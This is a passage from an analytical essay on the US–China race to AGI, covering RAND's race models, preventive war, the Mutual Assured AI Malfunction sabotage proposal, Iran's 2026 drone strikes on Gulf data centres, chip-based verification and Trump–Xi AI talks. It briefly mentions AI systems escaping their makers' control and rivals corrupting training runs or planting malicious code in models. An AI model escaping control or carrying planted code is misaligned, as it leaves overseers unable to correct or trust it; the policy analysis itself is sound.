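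*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, uses a simple model to explain why two countries might race even if both know this. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

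Suppose the other country is being careful. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it brings the cost c. Now suppose the other country has already accelerated. Both will pay c whatever happens, so a country that stays careful gives up part of its chance of being first and avoids nothing. It is therefore always better to accelerate when the other side does. Acceleration is the better choice in both cases if

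(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone brings a gain of 2 before costs. The table uses these values to show each country's expected payoff when c is low and when it is high.

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
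| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a cost of 1, each country gains by accelerating whether or not the other does, so both accelerate and finish with 5 instead of 6. With a cost of 3, neither wants to accelerate if the other is careful. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will, and they finish with 3. An agreement to be careful is then possible, but it depends on each country trusting the other to keep it.

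Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unknown time. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Call p the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return to each country when both are careful, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If both countries have to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, being careful is stable when

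((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier numbers and a cost of 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the agreement holds only if careful development yields more than 1 extra per round. If the chance is only 10 percent, about 0.11 extra is enough. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems to get closer, which is also when the risk of a preventive attack rises. If countries can respond to each other's choices, the threat to accelerate permanently after one violation can also support cooperation, mainly when AGI seems distant.

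The model assumes the two countries are equals, so it fits a world where the United States has lost its compute lead better than it fits the present. A country almost certain to be first could gain little by hurrying. But the follower might gain more, and once it sped up, the leader would have no reason to hold back. A hardware lead lets the leader be careful only if the follower also holds back or is too far behind for its pace to matter.

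The RAND model includes war only as part of the shared cost, so it cannot show which side would attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. When Root adds growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend, cooperation can become worthwhile.

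These results depend heavily on how leaders value being first, and nobody has measured that. Under the RAND condition, two experts who agree about the dangers of AGI can still disagree about whether a race is avoidable if one thinks second place is nearly as good as first and the other thinks it is a disaster.

### Whether a faster transition is safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that it could be safer for the two countries to go faster than to slow down. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania in which the contributors take different positions on the race.

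Kreps thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do or how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while still learning to live with nuclear weapons. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave fewer chances for a mistake. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or to sanctions. If rivals' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

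Kreps's argument depends on speed, and it also assumes that governments can see roughly how far others have got, from published test results or the amount of compute they use. She suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring the energy that data centres draw. She acknowledges that a country that opens itself to inspection may lose out to one that does not, and that China in particular might see an advantage in secrecy. She also expects AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, so the faster transition she has in mind may not happen in the next few years.

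Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem. AI companies already shorten their safety testing when competition is fierce, and he expects governments to take similar risks as they adopt AI for national security. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, governments would have very little time to build the monitoring that Kreps wants.

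Kreps has a good answer to wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but the commitment problem can cause war without one. The leading state in the worked example attacks because it knows exactly how far its chance of winning will fall. A perfect forecast would make such a state more certain that it should attack. The motive is also stronger when the same shift happens faster. But a very fast shift might leave the declining state no time to prepare an attack, so the danger may be greatest when the shift is fast enough to alarm a government but slow enough for it to respond.

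Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could also enable countries to make binding commitments, for example by monitoring arms control agreements. That would remove the cause of the war in the worked example. But the follower would need to be able to bind itself before the shift, and the technology might arrive only as part of it.

### Why leaders may hold back

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why even a government with a motive for preventive war may decide against it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might stop it, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

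The first of these reasons may not last. The same paper quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Bessent has spoken as if the United States could not recover from losing to China. These statements may be meant to win support for American companies, and neither man has proposed attacking China over AI. But if leaders came to believe them literally, they would expect the winner to gain the kind of lasting, decisive advantage that is most dangerous under RAND's framework.

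Nuclear weapons are a more durable reason for restraint, because their effect does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but they do not rule out war. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. For that to happen, leaders would only have to be less willing to back down in an existing dispute, rather than decide to start a war over AI.

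Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state escape nuclear retaliation, but Karl Mueller warns that a government might still attack if it feared that a rival was about to gain that ability. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories, because opposing armies adapt. Policymakers who believed this would have less reason to race or to strike early.

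Mueller describes ways to discourage a preventive attack without changing anyone's view of AI. A country can protect or hide its facilities so that an attack is unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or offer transparency and shared technology to make peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation are weakest against sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hiding facilities also makes it harder for rivals to see a programme's progress, which would increase the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

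Sabotage is therefore a more plausible result of a shift in AI power than deliberate war, though it could lead to war if the victim retaliated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent against any bid for AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response essay, instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mutual restraint would have to overcome the commitment problem, since each government would need to believe that the other would still hold back once it had the stronger AI.

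## The case that rough parity deters

A dominant state can frighten its rivals into fighting, while states that can badly hurt each other have reason to be careful. On this view, a smaller American lead in compute could make war less likely. China would have less reason to fear that the United States was about to disarm or coerce it, and the United States would have less hope of succeeding if it tried. War could become less likely even as the United States became more likely to lose one. This argument applies only once the two countries are roughly level, and the commitment problem could still cause a war before then.

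Even odds do not always deter. In the earlier example, where victory was worth 100 and each side would lose 40 by fighting, two evenly matched governments would both expect to gain from war. If each would lose 60, neither would attack at even odds, though a government with an 80 percent chance of winning would. If each would lose more than 100, neither would attack at any odds.

Nuclear powers normally expect losses above 100, so a change in their odds of winning matters little. On this view, a lead in AI becomes dangerous if it could shield the leader from nuclear retaliation and so make war worth fighting again.

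### Vulnerability without equality

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", a peace between unequal nuclear powers that depends on each remaining vulnerable to the other. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, but it needs only enough to survive an attack and hit back. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk a major American city to do so. They find the same idea in a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to remove incentives for a first strike by favouring weapons that could survive one.

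If the same holds for AI, China needs only enough chips to keep American AI from making Chinese nuclear forces useless, even if that is fewer than the United States has. Cutting the American advantage in compute from tenfold to twofold could remove China's strongest reason to attack if the United States is close to being able to make those forces useless, but it would hardly change the risk of war if the United States is nowhere near that point.

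### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence in AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and destroy everyone else. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

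Rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give one state a monopoly on superintelligence. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from today's use of AI to help human researchers.

Rivals would begin with espionage to learn how far the project had got. They might then covertly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If the project continued, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The project's government could back down at any stage.

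Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat believable because AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced ones use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI. A government has less reason to attempt a bid for monopoly if it knows its rivals can wreck it. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss what would provoke them, agree to inspections, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

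Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. But a strike on a project that might become dangerous in a year or two is a preventive attack, even if a small one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want the United States to give up its lead. They want the country to make AI chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply, and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists. Under MAIM, a country could own most of the world's compute as long as its rivals could still wreck its data centres.

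A smaller lead might still make sabotage less likely. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM argues that the incentive to sabotage comes from the gap between two countries' AI, however capable that AI is. If both governments were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. The commenter adds that a lead of a few months could become a large gap in ability once AI research sped up. Two countries with equal numbers of chips could therefore still have reason to sabotage each other if one had automated its research first.

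### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by starting from the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. But under these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than waiting.

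The United States could avoid provoking such an attack if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but China could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a race so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

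A China with nearly as much compute as the United States would be in such a race. It would have less reason to start a war, but both countries would be more likely to build AI they could not control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is, but they argue that the risk is higher if AI improves as suddenly as the case for racing assumes.

Winning the race could also destroy the political system the winner set out to defend, because whoever controlled a superintelligence able to overpower other countries could use it to overpower their own. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, so they value winning far less than supporters of the race do. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

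If p is the chance that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A country does better by holding back if p is above one-ninth, so it needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back too. The race model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND has the same form when the shared penalty for racing is 3, but its payoffs would require a country to be two-thirds confident. If winning alone were worth more than 10 in the first example, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The payoffs in that example are invented, so they show only how much the case for cooperation depends on what leaders think victory is worth.

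Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will race. Inspections that brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

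Their argument applies to a race for superintelligence, and they say the United States could pursue a general technological lead without such a race. But the same chips serve both purposes, so China might not believe that the United States was seeking only a general lead.

### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM works only if governments can tell when a rival has gone too far. *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Two are that a rival cannot take the forbidden action without crossing a line that others can see, and that the threat outweighs what the rival hopes to gain. David Abecassis wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

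Abecassis thinks fully automated research is too late a line to draw. AI that can do research alone might quickly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack on nuclear forces. Companies would also approach the line gradually, giving AI a little more of the research with each model, so no single step would seem to justify an attack. An earlier line would be hard to place, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

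In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's main objection is that AI development is hard to observe. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They fear that governments watching each other for a poorly defined moment of danger would misread what they saw.

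Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a company's gradual automation of its research might go unnoticed, unlike a national blackout.

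They also suggest that small acts of sabotage could show a rival what will not be tolerated. The rival would have to know who had done it and why, because it can't learn what to stop doing from a training run that fails for unknown reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, and that is true if the aim is only to delay a project.

Inspections would make progress easier to see, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to make the threat. He would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at advanced chip factories or the large concentrations of compute that the most capable models need. These are far easier to monitor than research, but the American lead consists largely of such concentrations, so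 the United States would have to limit the data centres it is now racing to build.

### What sabotage could achieve

Rehman and colleagues point out that a government loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and sabotage would succeed 80 percent of the time. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while stopping is worth 0. The threat would deter the government only if sabotage succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

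Sabotage with a lower chance of success could still deter if it did wider damage. If successful sabotage also destroyed something else worth 20 to the government, going ahead would be worth −6, and the government would stop. Abecassis warns that MAIM would probably have to rely on this kind of punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war than an attack confined to the AI project.

Abecassis doubts that confined attacks would succeed often enough. Developers who discovered a corrupted training run could restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware would have to work on different kinds of machines with different owners, who could switch them off once they noticed it. In exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams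 often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, only more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited.

Bombing would be more thorough, but Rehman and colleagues do not think either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country might also be able to block an attack if it had already reached superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without completely stopping a rival. A government that expects attacks on fully automated research may choose safer methods, and it cannot spend on AI what it spends on protection. If it ignores repeated warnings and hides its project, others will at least know its intentions. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, adds that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had. The United States might then be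 afraid to use the model in its own weapons.

### Keeping sabotage limited

Even effective sabotage might lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and the United States, knowing this, might ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack could look more serious than the attacker intended.

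Hendrycks and Khoja consider such dangers part of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to strike a rival close to a monopoly whether or not anyone had named the strategy, and that without agreed steps they would strike less predictably. This is a fair reply if governments would act that way, but if they wouldn't, urging them to threaten sabotage would create a new danger.

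Delaney has estimated how likely the whole sequence is. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result. His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war.

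A government that wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places, so that attacks killed fewer people, and accept weaker computer security, so that rivals could see its progress. One that preferred to race would do the reverse and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney recommends neither, because the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make AI safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

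### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf in early March 2026, after a large American and Israeli assault on Iran. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*).

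Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. They disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The outages affected banks and payment systems, according to Kahn's (2026) *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Amazon later said the Emirati region could not reliably support its customers, and Iran later named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia and Oracle, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

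The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are hard to protect. They also suggest that a country doesn't need much compute to threaten someone else's. Iran is not a leading AI power, but it had drones and was close enough to use them. If peace depends on data centres being vulnerable, a rival far behind in chips might still be able to threaten them with missiles and drones.

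But we can learn less from the attacks about whether MAIM would work between the United States and China. Iran struck a handful of sites near its own territory, which is much easier than reaching hundreds in the American interior. The reported damage was to commercial services, and nobody has shown that it interrupted the training of an advanced model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* points out that the American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude. The armed forces did not disclose whether the strikes affected them. The war had already begun, so the attacks also cannot show whether bombing a data centre in peacetime would start one.

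### Stability without threats

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that nuclear peace came from weapons that could survive an attack, so neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would instead keep countries permanently ready to strike first. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely, and disperse and defend their own systems.

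He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that neither country faces a moment when it must attack or submit. He also sees little sign that leaders in either country expect such a moment. If he is wrong about the pace, the promises would face the commitment problem.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy starts from the same concern with survival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They want to ensure that the United States can avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. If it could, falling behind would be less frightening and American leaders would have less reason to attack a rival that was catching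 up. RAND has also argued that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

Mazarr considers protected data centres stabilising, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear a race in which AI projects are heavily protected. They may be thinking of different things to protect. Protecting a data centre that runs a country's defences, like protecting a missile submarine, lets the country respond to an attack. But a protected project to build superintelligence could let one country escape every other country's power to respond. The two are hard to separate because the same building, with the same chips, can do both jobs.

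### Checks built into chips

Governments could reduce this uncertainty with hardware-enabled guarantees, which are checks built into the chips. A secure processor attached to an AI chip would record agreed facts, such as how many chips were working together and how much computation they had done. It would sign the record with a secret key, so an inspector could detect a forgery without seeing the model or its data. A stricter version would stop the chip if a job exceeded an agreed limit.

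Hendrycks and Khoja mention a simpler check, verifying where chips are, which *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends. A server can send a chip a message and time its signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light can travel only 1,500 kilometres and back in that time. This could expose smuggling, though it would not show what the chip was doing.

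Limits built into chips would ease the commitment problem if a country could not secretly remove them. But a country physically controls its own chips and could try to extract the keys or bypass the secure processor. Older chips would lack the limits, and a hidden factory could make chips without them.

Katzke and Futerman are generally optimistic about verification. They argue that it has worked best for activities that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and are not integrated into the economy, and they think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. This seems doubtful while companies develop their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers.

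The American lead makes these guarantees easier to introduce, because American companies design most of the chips and could add the feature to all of them. But China would have good reason to suspect that a chip designed by its rival contained a hidden off switch. If China made its own advanced chips, it could build in checks that it trusted, but the United States would have to trust them too. Losing the lead would therefore make an agreement more equal but harder to set up.

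### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help in a crisis over sabotage, because one government could ask the other about a failed training run or a runaway system before deciding that it was under attack.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported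 more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Human control could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not reassure a government that feared a deliberate attack by a rival with much better AI. Neither the US nor China announced limits on AI development or a way to inspect the other's projects. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but gave no details or timetable, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

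The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his speech at the summit. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day he met Xi. The United States was offering to talk about the dangers of AI while trying to widen its lead. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December, about three weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

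## The case for and against many holders of compute

Gulf, European and Asian countries, and not just China, could shrink the American lead in compute by building up their own. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether a bipolar world, with two dominant powers, is more peaceful than a multipolar one, with three or more powers of comparable strength. Both sides' arguments apply to compute, but most of the countries now building data centres still depend on other countries for chips.

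### Two powers or several

Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew, as they argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* highlights two of their reasons. First, in a bipolar world every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, a state's opponent on one issue may be its ally on the next, so it has reason to keep any quarrel limited. Second, each government must divide its attention among more rivals, which makes it harder for any two to drive each other into an arms race.

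Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argued that a world with several great powers is more dangerous than a world with two. When there are several, nobody can be sure who threatens whom or who will deal with a threat, and an aggressive leader can hope, as Hitler did, that his opponents will not unite in time. When there are only two, each always knows whom to watch. They may overreact to each other, but Waltz considered that the lesser evil, because overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and leads to limited wars, while miscalculation among several powers can bring the great powers themselves to war.

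Waltz also thought that equal allies drag each other into wars. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally, so it had to follow when Austria-Hungary went to war. In 1956 the United States refused to support Britain and France in their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, which it could do because its own security did not depend on them.

Both sides qualified their claims. Deutsch and Singer left out the effects of any radical change in weapons, which is a serious omission if AI turns out to be such a change. They also expected multipolar systems to destroy themselves eventually, though more slowly than tightly bipolar ones. According to *Unrest Assured*, Waltz later admitted that his 1964 article had confused peace with stability, since a bipolar system could last a long time and still have many wars.

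### Counting the pairs

A group of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could go to war. The table also shows how much attention each power can give each rival if it divides its attention equally, and how many ways the powers could split into two camps if all took sides.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Possible splits into two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
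| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 15 |

Deutsch and Singer's case rests on each state having less attention to give any one other state as the number of states grows. Waltz would point to the growing number of pairs of states and possible coalitions. He wrote that uncertainty about states' relative strength multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength of coalitions is hard to estimate (Waltz 2000).

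More powers make the world safer, as Deutsch and Singer argue, only if the risk of war between each pair falls faster than the attention they give each other. In an invented example, two powers have a 5 percent chance of going to war in a decade. If there were five powers and each pair had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 percent. If each pair's risk fell in proportion to attention, to 1.25 percent, the chance of at least one war would still be about 12 percent.

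That could happen if a war required both governments to be preoccupied with each other. The risk for each pair would then fall to a sixteenth of its old level, and the overall chance of war to about 3 percent. Deutsch and Singer instead assumed that a quarrel needs some minimum share of a government's attention before it leads towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 30 percent, five powers that divided their attention equally would not fight.

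Real governments do not divide their attention equally. The United States and China could stay focused on each other no matter how many data centres other countries built. Their rivalry would then be as dangerous as before, and there would be nine more pairs of countries that could come into conflict. Sabotaging a rival's AI also takes only one government's attention, so the more favourable assumption about war does not apply to it.

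### Evidence from earlier systems

Wayman tested the two theories on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. He separated the distribution of power among states from how they lined up as friends and enemies. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, as Waltz's argument suggests. But war was more likely when alliances formed two hostile blocs, which supports Deutsch and Singer. Only the finding about power also held in the nineteenth century. These are correlations from a small number of major powers, so they cannot show what caused the wars.

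Wayman's reasoning implies that five states with large amounts of compute would be a bad arrangement if they lined up behind Washington and Beijing. Two strong states with many others in between would be better, because countries on good terms with both can host talks, propose compromises and help each side back down without humiliation. He also warns that a state that feels threatened may worsen a quarrel among its opponents to split them.

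The political scientist Richard Rosecrance also preferred a mixture of bipolar and multipolar systems, a "bi-multipolar" world that he hoped would combine the advantages of both (Haas 1970, *International Subsystems*). He expected a world of many powers to have fewer arms races but more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. Haas's statistical comparison of past systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii found that multipolar systems tended to have more frequent wars. However, systems with more powers also tended to have more members, and therefore more states that could fight.

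Three may be a particularly bad number of holders. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that systems of three great powers are more warlike than those with two or with more than three. In Motin's account, the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and if one power declines suddenly, the other two race to take advantage. But the cases come from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and from China in the third and sixth centuries AD, when rulers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

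### Owning chips and hosting them

Having data centres on its territory does not make a country an independent power. Späth argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer of AI production for itself, however much it spends. The others can only choose among forms of "managed dependency", by deciding whom to rely on and negotiating the terms. He thinks many of them are wrong to compete for the most advanced models, because openly available models are good enough for their needs. If he is right, the spread of data centres will help many countries use AI well without making any of them a new great power.

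If the Emirates fell out with Washington, they could seize the data centres that American cloud companies run there, but they would need people to operate the machines and would have trouble replacing the machines. An Emirati company that owned and ran American chips would be in a stronger position. Those chips would keep working after the United States stopped selling new ones, so the country would be fairly independent in a crisis lasting weeks. Over several years, it would fall behind as its chips aged and other countries bought better ones.

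Europe's planned data centres will have the same weakness if they use American chips. But the Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines in return, and South Korea could withhold memory. Counting data centres therefore understates the independence of South Korea and the Netherlands and overstates that of the Gulf states.

Waltz might find this dependence reassuring. If the United States could cut off four other countries' chip supplies, those countries would find it hard to drag it into their wars, much as Britain and France were unable to in 1956. But the dependence also weakens the case that those countries would keep the peace between Washington and Beijing, because China would have little reason to trust a mediator whose chip supply the United States could cut off.

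A country that did business with both the United States and China would be a better intermediary. Some Chinese companies already use data centres abroad, which gives Beijing a reason to want those buildings left alone. It also gives Washington a reason to demand that the host country turn Chinese customers away. A host facing that demand has to choose between the two powers, and so loses its value as an intermediary.

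Hosting data centres can also expose a country to a war it is not part of, as the Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed. Spreading hardware across more countries makes the total stock harder to destroy, but it also gives an attacker more targets and could draw more governments into the conflict.

Some proposals would have the countries that control chips form a club. Under one called Chips for Peace, members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that did not join. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and warns that such clubs risk dividing the world into permanent ranks.

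Nuclear precedents suggest that the timing of such a club matters. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to research that Hatz reviews, the later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

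If AI follows that pattern, the United States and China will agree to limit other countries' compute only once neither has a commanding lead. By then more countries may have their own compute, and they would have to accept the limits too. A period with two equal powers could therefore make an agreement easier. If American dominance gave way directly to many holders, nobody might be able to organise one.

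### Race models and accidents

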